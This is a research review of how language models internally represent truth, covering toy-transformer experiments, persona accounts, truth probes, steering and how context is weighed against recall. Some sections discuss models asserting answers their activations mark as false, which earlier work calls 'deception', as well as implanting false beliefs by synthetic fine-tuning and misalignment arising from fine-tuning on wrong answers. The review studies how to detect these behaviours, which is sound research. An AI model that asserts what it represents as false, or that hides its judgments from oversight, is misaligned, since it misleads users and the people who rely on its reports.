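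A linear probe can't use this yet, because the leftover terms point in a different direction for each false claim. For example, the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same two countries and two cities as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so any linear score gives both sets the same total. No threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

Normalisation, a standard step in transformers, solves the problem. In this model it divides the vector by its length. If all the coefficients are 1 and we ignore the smaller terms that depend on position, the vector at the token y contains a component for the token and one for its position, each of size 1. A true pair adds nothing, so the squared length is 2. A false pair adds four terms, each of size ½ because attention averages over two tokens, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. After the division,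 the position component is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for every true pair, and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for every false one. A probe can therefore separate true pairs from false ones just by checking whether this coordinate is above or below, say, 0.64.

The same division changes the model's prediction. After a true pair, the vector at x′ is shorter, so dividing by its length leaves a larger component for the recalled attribute g(x′), and the model predicts it more confidently. After a false pair, the model spreads its probability more evenly, and g(x), the correct attribute of the earlier subject, gets as much probability as g(x′). The signal in this small model can therefore be read out, and it also affects the prediction, mainly by adjusting how much the model relies on its own recall.

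### Memorising first, encoding truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, including its token vectors and attention, on text with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, whether or not the first pair was true. After about 7,500 batches, a probe suddenly became able to separate true from false sequences. At about the same time, the model began giving the correct attribute less probability after a false pair. As in the simpler version, the probe worked only on activations after normalisation.

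It makes sense that the model memorises facts before it learns to track T, since it can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't learned. Memorising also reduces the loss far more. A model that guesses evenly among 512 attributes has a loss of 9 bits per guess, and memorising the facts removes nearly all of that on true examples. Tracking T then reduces the loss by another 0.08 bits.

With a higher share of true examples (ρ), the signal took longer to appear, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1 it never appeared, because the model learned to ignore the first pair. When the researchers fixed the attention so that the model couldn't ignore that pair, a truth signal arose even from purely true text. Deleting every false sentence from the training text might therefore remove one reason for the model to represent falsehood at all.

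The researchers found the same order with ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They joined pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false and trained small transformers of 2, 5 and 9 layers on them. They trained each model on only one kind of fact, so the results show how a model could learn to detect false statements about, say, workplaces, but not whether the same direction would also pick out false statements about capitals. Researchers have reported truth directions in large models that do carry over from one subject to another, which is harder to explain.

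### Whether false claims cluster in real text

The argument depends on falsehoods clustering in the text that models learn from. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Of the 71,274 events labelled as certain either way, 2.09% were certain not to have happened. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have this label about 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

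This is weaker support than it looks, because annotators for *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) were told to judge each event from the text alone. In "The company did not pay the ransom", the payment would count as an event that certainly did not happen, even if the sentence is true. The clustering therefore shows that articles that deny one event tend to deny others, as a report on a cancelled concert would, but not that articles containing one false claim tend to contain others. The latter is plausible for conspiracy sites and careless advertising, but showing it would take documents whose claims had been fact-checked.

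### What large models do

If models have learned that falsehoods cluster, false statements in the prompt should make them less likely to give correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability the model gave to the next person's correct language was about 4.55 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones.

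The hypothesis predicts this effect, but it could have another cause. The false sentences were about the same relation as the test sentence, so the model may just have picked up a local pattern of matching people's names with the wrong languages. A stronger test would put false statements about chemistry before a question about languages.

The researchers used steering to test whether Llama uses its truth signal. A probe on the model's activations separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. The researchers subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference to every position at layer 11. This generally made the correct language more probable, even after false sentences, so the direction affects the output. However, the test can't show whether the direction represents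 truth or confidence, because a vector that simply made the model rely more on its recalled answer would have the same effect. In the one-layer model, the truth signal does almost exactly that.

It is also uncertain whether large models develop the signal in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, using prompts whose opening statements were all true or all false. The entropy gap in the table is how much more spread out the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

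| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Recall and the truth signal rose together in Pythia, with little sign of the two separate phases and long delay seen in the small model. The researchers suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. The entropy gap did keep widening after recall levelled off, but the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the signal, which built up gradually over many layers. The same incentive may therefore apply to large models even if this mechanism does not.

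Large models do not improve steadily during training either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well checkpoints of the open model OLMo3 distinguish what is true from what sounds true. The prompt contained obvious examples labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance rose and fell suddenly between checkpoints, while results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. On an arithmetic test with a misleading pattern in the answers, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% to 0% and back within 40 billion tokens, after it had already been trained on more than 2 trillion.

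Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. Their test measures answers, so the model could still have an internal truth signal when some other cue determines its output. Still, their result is a reason to test more than simple facts, because a misconception often sounds truer than the correct statement, while a false sentence about someone's native language rarely does.

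### The persona account

A model could also separate truth from falsehood by inferring who probably wrote a text. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that no single source is right about everything, so a model has to connect sources that are reliable on different subjects to learn a general notion of truth. They propose that such sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that the model groups them into a truthful persona. The model would then infer the persona from the context and continue the text accordingly.

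For their first piece of evidence, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and probed its activations before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful better than chance, with an F1 score (which takes both misses and false alarms into account) of about 65%. Alpaca hadn't written anything yet, so it must have been responding to something in the question. Joshi and colleagues think this was probably the question's style or a false presupposition in it. The probe might also have been detecting which questions tend to be answered with myths, which wouldn't require the model to represent an author.

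Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on two ordinary question-answering datasets didn't improve it. The new facts couldn't have helped with the test questions, so they conclude that the training made the model adopt a truthful persona.

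But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned a habit of answering "no" that suits this test. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. These results are better evidence that a model can learn to give wrong answers in general than that it can learn to give right ones.

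Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the training text by training small transformers on equations that each began with the name of an agent, meaning an imaginary author. Every operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one corpus, some agents used the true interpretation of nearly every operator and others rarely did. When a new agent had been right about three operators, the model trained on this corpus used the true interpretation of a fourth for that agent. In another corpus, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The model trained on this corpus used the false interpretation of the fourth operator for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar training agent was wrong about that operator.

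Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. In one version of this view, the base model implicitly assigns probabilities to hypotheses about a text's context, including what sort of author wrote it, and fine-tuning raises some of those probabilities. Wrong medical answers in the fine-tuning data would then be evidence that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic, which could explain why a model trained on them also behaves harmfully in unrelated situations. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this view is too strong, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain.

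Marks and colleagues also distinguish three reasons why a character in a story might say that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong. The author may be unable to make the character more accurate, perhaps because the author also believes the claim. Or the line may serve some other purpose, such as carrying a coded message. They think that one of the first two reasons usually explains an assistant's bizarre mistakes. Only the first implies that the model contains the information needed to correct the mistake.

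### What would tell the two accounts apart

The accounts overlap, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to make the persona idea measurable. They differ in what the model has to infer and from what evidence. In Ravfogel's artificial text, the model can infer T only by checking a claim against its memory. In Joshi's arithmetic data, the agent's name comes before the equation, so the model can predict an error without checking anything. A persona can also include more than a single bit, such as a style, interests and particular beliefs, some true and some false.

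One way to test this is to put false claims in polished encyclopedic prose and true ones in badly spelled forum posts, then measure the model's confidence in the next fact. If that confidence depends on the style, the model is relying on recognising the source, and if it depends on whether the earlier claims are true, the model must be checking them against its memory, though it could well do both.

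Another test would be to measure which answers become more likely after a false claim. A flat-earther probably doubts the moon landing but can probably name the capital of France. If the model represents the author in any detail, a flat-earth passage should raise the probability of related conspiracy theories without changing the probability of "Paris". If the model tracks only a general true/false signal, the passage should also lower the probability of "Paris" and spread the difference over many wrong cities.

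There is some evidence that language models represent whether a claim is true separately from who would believe it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that separates claims people of a certain era believed from claims that were false even by that era's standards. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to that of a truth probe, so a claim's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. However, according to the paper, its truth probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood.

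### Truth by majority

In both sets of artificial experiments, the researchers decided what counted as true. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. That works for Churchill's nationality, but it would give the wrong result for a misconception that appears more often than its correction. If most passages about how much of their brains people use give the figure as 10%, the recalled attribute is "10%", and a page with the correct answer, "all", produces the mismatch. The mechanism would then treat the correct page as false and make the model less confident about the next fact.

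A longer document could correct this. A neurology page may contradict the model's memory about the 10% claim but match it on twenty other points, so most of the evidence would still indicate that the page is reliable. The model could then learn to predict "all" on such pages. But its recall would have to depend on the type of document. That dependence is closer to a persona, and the four-token model can't represent it.

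False claims in Ravfogel's text are also random, whereas misconceptions are more like coherent errors. Suppose that every subject has one correct attribute and one popular false one, and that false examples always use the popular one. For a model that has memorised both, inferring T still reduces the average loss on the last token by H₂(ρ) bits, to zero. But T now separates two consistent sets of claims, and only their frequency distinguishes the true set from the false one. The same is true of Joshi's arithmetic experiment, where the "true" interpretation was a random choice and the model learned to tell two groups of agents apart. A model can therefore learn to separate two sets of claims internally without learning which set is true.

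Even when the signal matches the truth, pretraining can reward a model for using it to continue a falsehood. After a false pair in Ravfogel's text, all 512 attributes are equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 9 bits. A model that still gave the correct attribute a probability of 99% would have an average loss of about 15.6 bits, because the next attribute would almost always be a different one. The better a base model is at detecting that a document is unreliable, the more it can reduce its loss by giving the correct answer less probability there.

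Joshi and colleagues probed the last layer of their arithmetic model just before it answered and found both the true and the false answer there. Whether or not the agent was truthful, one probe recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and another recovered the false answer in 79–96%, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then chosen the one that fit the agent's truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for truthfulness may work by changing this choice, without having to teach the model new answers, but they tested the mechanism only in a four-layer model trained on arithmetic.

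## What probes for truth measure

Joshi and colleagues used an invented setting, so they could check their probes against the answers they knew each imaginary author would give. Researchers who probe a large model have only its activations and their own list of true and false statements. What the probe detects depends on which statements they choose and where in the model they look.

### Building a probe

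Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the usual method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model with 32 layers, and recorded the residual stream at the full stop, the only position where the model can attend to the whole sentence. For each layer, they fitted a probe to 1,116 of the sentences and tested it on the other 478. They then tested the same probes on other kinds of statements, such as negated sentences and sums.

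Without a final full stop, the last token of "The Sun is a star" is "star" and that of its false partner is "planet", so a probe could respond to the words themselves. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) left out the full stop and reported an average AUC of 0.534 across six small models before any layer had processed the text, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, so any difference at that position must come from the model's processing.

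The simplest linear probe only requires averaging. If μ₊ is the average activation of the true training statements and μ₋ that of the false ones, the direction and the score of a new activation h are

d = μ₊ − μ₋,  score(h) = d · (h − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2),

and a positive score means "true". Suppose, for illustration, that activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and that the first four sentences in the table were the training set.

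| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 14 |
| Dortmund is in Germany (true) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Dortmund is in France (false) | (−1, −1) | −6 |
| Paris is in Germany (false) | (−1, −3) | −14 |
| Paris is not in Germany (true) | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so d is (2, 4) and the midpoint is zero. The probe gets all four training sentences right and both negated sentences wrong. The first coordinate follows truth in all six sentences, but the second follows it only in the four without "not" and reverses in the other two. The probe relies mostly on the second coordinate because the two averages differ more there. If the training set had also contained equally many negated sentences around the last two points, the averages would have been (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe would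 have ignored the second coordinate.

Real models can behave similarly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a direction computed from affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones. A direction computed from both kinds had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated sentences.

### How the search for a truth direction developed

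Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that needs no labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) explains that it looks for a direction along which the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation add up to one. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the result showed that models represent whether a claim is factual even when they generate the wrong answer. But the probabilities could also add up to one along a direction for popular opinion, because when most people accept a statement, they usually reject its negation.

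In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on statements labelled true or false, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated versions of them. Marks and Tegmark argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a single linear direction could separate true statements from false ones, and that it worked across subjects and sentence forms. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements by finding two directions, like the two coordinates in the example. One follows truth in general, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not".

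Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the balance between these two directions changes from layer to layer. Their probe for simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so the direction it found in those early layers didn't represent truth. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated statements explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. The general direction was dominant by the middle layers, where the probe also worked on negated statements.

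The instruction also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the best direction for the bare statement. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on models' own answers. At the end of the answer, a probe distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an average AUC of 0.741. This rose to 0.812 after a question asking whether the answer was correct. So some of the information was present before the question, but asking for a judgment made it easier to read. This is relevant to misconceptions because a user who mentions one in passing usually isn't asking whether it is true.

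Probes can also fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences that say how many of two cities are in a given country, and its AUC fell to 0.57 when the sentences listed five cities. A probe trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations fell below 0.65 on sums with three. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that results may differ for larger ones.

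### Statements that are neither true nor false

A two-way probe has to classify every statement as true or false, including statements the model has learned nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this using statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They point out that a middling score could mean either that the model has no information or that the probe reads the model's information poorly.

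An alternative method uses three linear probes, each of which separates one category (true, false or neither) from the other two. The training procedure searches for the tokens that carry the signal instead of always using the last token. A further step turns the scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains several labels, the prediction is uncertain.

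Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the method to 16 open models and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They report a separate signal for "neither" and that truth and falsehood were not mirror images of each other. Common two-way probes didn't give a reliable direction that carried over, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. If this is right, a low score on a truth probe could indicate falsehood, or it could mean that the model has no support for either the claim or its denial.

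The "neither" category includes statements with invented names and statements from well-known fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, moved one group at a time into the "true" class, retrained the three-way method's probe, and counted how many real facts it no longer classified as true. Moving the statements with invented names caused the probe to stop classifying up to 32.7% of real facts as true. Moving the fictional statements had a much smaller effect, because they lay further from the facts in activation space.

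This experiment changes the probe but not the model, so the 32.7% measures how close the invented statements are to factual ones, not how easily the model's beliefs change. Dies and colleagues tested that separately by putting 100 such statements in the prompt, to be taken as true, and then asking about real facts. The invented names again had the larger effect, and the models stopped accepting as many as 36.3% of the facts they had accepted before.

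### From a good score to a flag for falsehood

It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the model has some means of flagging false claims. The inference needs four premises:

1. The probe separates true statements from false ones, including kinds of statement on which it wasn't trained.
2. It responds to truth, and not to something that merely accompanies truth in the test statements.
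3. The researcher's labels match what the model has learned about the world.
4. The model's own later layers use the information that the probe reads.

The evidence for the first premise is good for short factual statements but poor beyond them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single facts also worked on two facts joined by "and", and somewhat less well on facts joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues found weaker transfer to general question-answering benchmarks. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) attributes part of the problem to training data, because a probe trained on one or a few datasets may learn their quirks. Training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. But according to *Correctness Is a Direction*, Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between similar tasks and failed between very different ones, so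 models may have several notions of truthfulness instead of one.

### Truth or something that accompanies it

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection is strong because it holds however well a probe scores on affirmative sentences. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is not detecting truth. The early-layer results in Poulis's experiment confirm this, but in the middle layers a probe trained only on affirmative sentences classified negated ones correctly. The objection therefore rules out only some probes, but it is a reason to include negated statements in every test.

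Plausibility is harder to rule out. "Paris is in France" is true, and it is also more probable as text than "Paris is in Germany", so a probe could tell them apart by measuring only how probable each sentence is. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset that helps separate truth from plausibility. It contains likely and unlikely tokens in text that makes no factual claims, so a probe trained on it sees no truth labels. Researchers can then test this probe on true and false statements, and a truth probe should do clearly better on the same statements.

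The most damaging evidence against probes for truth comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on something it learned, whether or not the result is correct. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training text. The same association would produce the correct answer to a question about where he taught law. For an obscure person, the model may have nothing to recall and just produce a likely city.

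The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 prompts of this kind, and it answered 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later positions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as driven by an association with the subject if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers. There were 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. They then trained probes to tell correct answers from each type of error.

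| Information given to the detector | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The figures are AUCs, and the pattern was similar in a second model, Mistral-7B. The probes in the middle column had been trained on exactly that type of error, so a lack of suitable examples doesn't explain their failure. The model also had trouble learning the difference. After it was fine-tuned to refuse when it would have made an error of the second type, it refused in 82% of new cases. After the same training on association-driven errors, it refused in only 33% of new cases.

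This is bad news for detecting misconceptions, which probably resemble the association-driven errors. These errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The brain and the figure of 10% are also often mentioned together. However, some of the errors' resemblance to correct answers was built into the experiment, because the researchers sorted errors by how much they depended on attention to the subject. The researchers acknowledge this, although interventions on other parts of the model gave similar results. An AUC of 0.69 is also well above chance. Finally, the researchers probed the model's internal states as it produced its own answers. It may process a finished claim by someone else differently, especially if the prompt asks whether the claim is correct.

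Recall and familiarity can't explain everything that probes detect either. Statements about Bikini Bottom are familiar, yet in Dies's experiment they lay further from the facts than statements about cities that don't exist. The strongest evidence comes from a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52", where the false answers were off by at most 10. When they applied it to statements about cities, its average AUC was 0.96, and it rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. Few people have written about 37 + 15, and there is no popular misconception about it, so it is hard to see how a probe for familiar text or common opinion could transfer from sums to cities.

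However, a probe for agreement with the model's own expectations could make it. The model may compute 52 as it reads the sum and recall France as it reads about Paris, and in both cases the probe could be detecting whether the next word matches what the model expects. That would be a real internal check, like the one in Ravfogel's small transformer, but it would also accept any misconception the model has learned.

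The same uncertainty affects attempts to separate truth from majority opinion. *Truth-value judgment in language models* acknowledges that it is hard to tell a model's "beliefs", if it has any, from commonly held ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that a truth probe isn't simply an opinion probe, since the direction it found for a past era's beliefs was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and the truth probe could still give the old beliefs higher scores on average. Comparing average scores would be more informative than measuring the angle.

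### Whose labels the probe learns

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that researchers label statements as true or false by checking facts about the world, whereas a probe is supposed to reveal what the model has learned. For example, a map shows that Bissau isn't in Congo, but the model may never have read about Bissau. A flexible enough probe trained on labels based on the map could learn to reproduce them from cues the model doesn't treat as signs of truth.

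The two sets of labels will mostly agree on uncontroversial facts, which is why researchers prefer such facts for training, but they differ when a model is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true/false statements and applied them to the model's own answers. The scores were an imperfect guide to whether an answer was correct, but they predicted whether the model would take it back. The paper concludes that the probes detect the model's belief, meaning its own judgment about what is true. If so, a probe that is working properly should classify a misconception the model has absorbed as true.

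Researchers can test this by implanting false beliefs, because they then know what the model was taught. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, then applied truth probes trained on other material. On statements built from multiple-choice questions, the probes strongly favoured the implanted falsehoods. But they tended to favour those falsehoods even before the fine-tuning, so the paper warns that the probes may just work badly in this format.

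Other researchers have tried to work without the labels. Vicidomini writes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "star" and "planet", and computes the direction along which the pairs differ most. Swapping the sentences in a pair turns their difference v into −v, which lies on the same line, so the result doesn't depend on which sentence counts as true. The researcher then chooses, once for the whole dataset, which end of the line to call "true". Someone still has to know that the two sentences in each pair differ in truth value, but the method can't fit the researcher's verdict on each claim.

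Jang and colleagues used differences too, but for another purpose. They wanted to separate a model's judgment from the words in which it has to express the judgment. A probe trained on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUC of 0.815, which dropped to 0.650 when the question was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" To correct for this, they gave the model the same answer under several instructions and subtracted the activations from one another. Since the answer was the same, the differences could only reflect the instruction. They lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of E are these directions and w is the original probe, the corrected probe is

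w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w,

which is what remains of w after subtracting everything that lies along them. Its AUC on the negated question was 0.802. A probe trained specifically on that question did hardly better, at 0.805. The improvement was larger when the models judged whether a reply was safe: the negated question reduced the ordinary probe to 0.480, and the correction brought it to 0.891.

The directions in E need no correctness labels, but w was usually trained on benchmark labels. Jang and colleagues therefore also trained w on the models' own answers to the plain question. The corrected probe could still recover those answers when the negated question led a model to express the opposite. A probe trained this way comes closer to measuring the model's own judgment, but it can't show that the judgment is correct.

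### Readable information and used information

A probe can score well even if the model's later layers don't use the information it detects, so researchers test for this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* describes a careful test in which the prompt lists Spanish words with translations and labels each translation TRUE or FALSE. The researchers scale the direction so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. They then add it while the model processes a false translation, such as "goat" for "fruta", and measure how much more likely the model is to write TRUE. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

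Jang and colleagues ran a similar test. With yes/no answers, one unit of steering raised the score of the response meaning "correct" by 2.39 relative to its opposite, which made the odds about 11 times as high. The effect was positive in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, and steering in random directions had almost no effect. When the model had to answer "B" for correct and "A" for incorrect, the increase was only 0.46, though it was still positive in 13 of the 14 combinations.

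These results make it likely that the direction affects the model's output. But both experiments asked the model to judge whether something was true, so they don't show whether the direction also affects other writing, such as an advertisement or a set of memory exercises. Steering also adds a signal that may be stronger than any the model produces by itself. Testing whether the model normally relies on the direction would require removing it and checking whether the model's judgments get worse.

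A model's answers are sometimes less accurate than a probe's, which some researchers have compared to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for more ordinary explanations by comparing probes with direct answers on three datasets: yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims written by volunteers and paid workers online (CREAK). The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-J. The last row uses a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities.

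| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement between the probe and the model. The model may answer confidently while the probe is unsure, which they call confabulation. The probe and the model may each do better on different questions. Or the probe may be confidently right while the model is confidently wrong. They call the third "deception" because earlier work did, but they don't claim that the model intends anything. This pattern was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

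Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% turn out to be right. The probes were much better calibrated than the direct answers, which isn't surprising, since they had been trained on examples of each task and the models hadn't. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 on BoolQ. So a probe may beat a model's direct answers only because the model wasn't trained for the task. The improvement from combining probes with direct answers suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

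GPT2-XL and GPT-J are base models and very weak by today's standards. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset, and they expect that better prompts would change the results on CREAK, where a score of 50.4% is what guessing would give. Their categories are still useful for assistants. Before anyone says that a model "knows" a claim is false while asserting it, the probe should be confident as well as correct, and the model should have had a fair chance to give the same answer.

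### What a probe should show on popular misconceptions

Testing a truth probe on misconceptions can show whether it measures truth, plausibility or popular opinion, especially if the test also includes true statements that most people find hard to believe. On easy facts, the probe would give the same answers whichever of the three it measured.

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
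| True | Paris is in France | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there |
| False | People use only 10% of their brains | Paris is in Germany |

A probe for truth should give high scores to both statements in the top row, and a probe for opinion to both in the left column. If the probe measures agreement with what the model has learned, its results should vary between models, and the myths a model has absorbed should score as true. The probe's training set should contain only uncontroversial facts about other subjects, because otherwise the probe could learn how myths are usually phrased.

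Savcisens, Dies, Poulis and Cheang all used facts about places, people, words, medicines or numbers, so none of their experiments fills in the whole table. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* has the right four groups for past eras. For Darwin, for example, the false claims that were once believed include the claim that an aether transmits light waves. However, the paper was designed to test how a role changes the scores. Vicidomini mixed items from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, with simple facts from CounterFact. A single direction reached an AUC of only 0.638 on the mixture, compared with 0.792 on the simple facts alone. A full linear probe reached 0.841 on the mixture, which means much of the information was there but did not lie along a single direction. The mixed scores don't show how either method did on the misconceptions alone.

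*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. On TruthfulQA, its probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while methods based on the model's output, such as asking it how likely an answer is to be true, reached only 0.44 to 0.64. This gap was specific to misconceptions. For Qwen2-7B, the model's own estimate scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.93 for its activations. On three ordinary datasets, the estimate scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as the activations. The paper attributes this to the model confidently asserting the popular wrong answer, so that its output reflects what people believe rather than whether it is correct.

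If that is right, it is the best evidence so far that a model can represent a misconception as false while endorsing it. It also conflicts with the idea that probes only measure agreement with the model's beliefs. But a probe trained on labelled examples from TruthfulQA could score highly by detecting cautious wording or denials, which are often the right answers there. *HalluLens* (2025) also points out that some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong or out of date. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues can't learn wording from labels, and it did less well on TruthfulQA, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.85.

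A stricter test would train the probe only on statements about cities and sums, then report its scores separately for myths the model rejects when asked and myths it endorses. High accuracy on the rejected myths would add little, since the model's answers already show that it can identify them. If the probe also gave low scores to the endorsed myths and high scores to equally surprising truths, neither popular opinion nor the model's stated belief could easily explain the result.

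## How a model weighs the prompt against what it learned

Suppose a model has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and someone gives it a document that names London instead, then asks for the capital. The model has one candidate answer from its weights and another from its context. It has no separate channels for the two that it could turn on or off, and it needs learned knowledge of English even to read the document. The components that recall facts and those that copy words from the context add their results to the same residual stream, and the answer depends on the total.

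### Adding up the scores

After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the final vector with a vector for that token. Because the final vector is a sum, the score is a sum too:

score(t) = u_t · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = u_t · c₁ + u_t · c₂ + … + u_t · cₙ,

where u_t is the vector for token t and each c is what one component added. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales all the contributions by the same factor and so doesn't change which token comes first. The scores in this table are invented.

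| Contribution | "Warsaw" | "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from the weights | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Copying from the document | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If these are the only two candidates, "Warsaw" has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. Suppose the document repeats its claim, so that copying adds 6.0 to "London" instead of 5.0. The total for "London" rises to 7.0, and the probability of "Warsaw" falls to 38%. A program that always picks the most probable token would switch from "Warsaw" to "London", although the weights support Warsaw as strongly as before.

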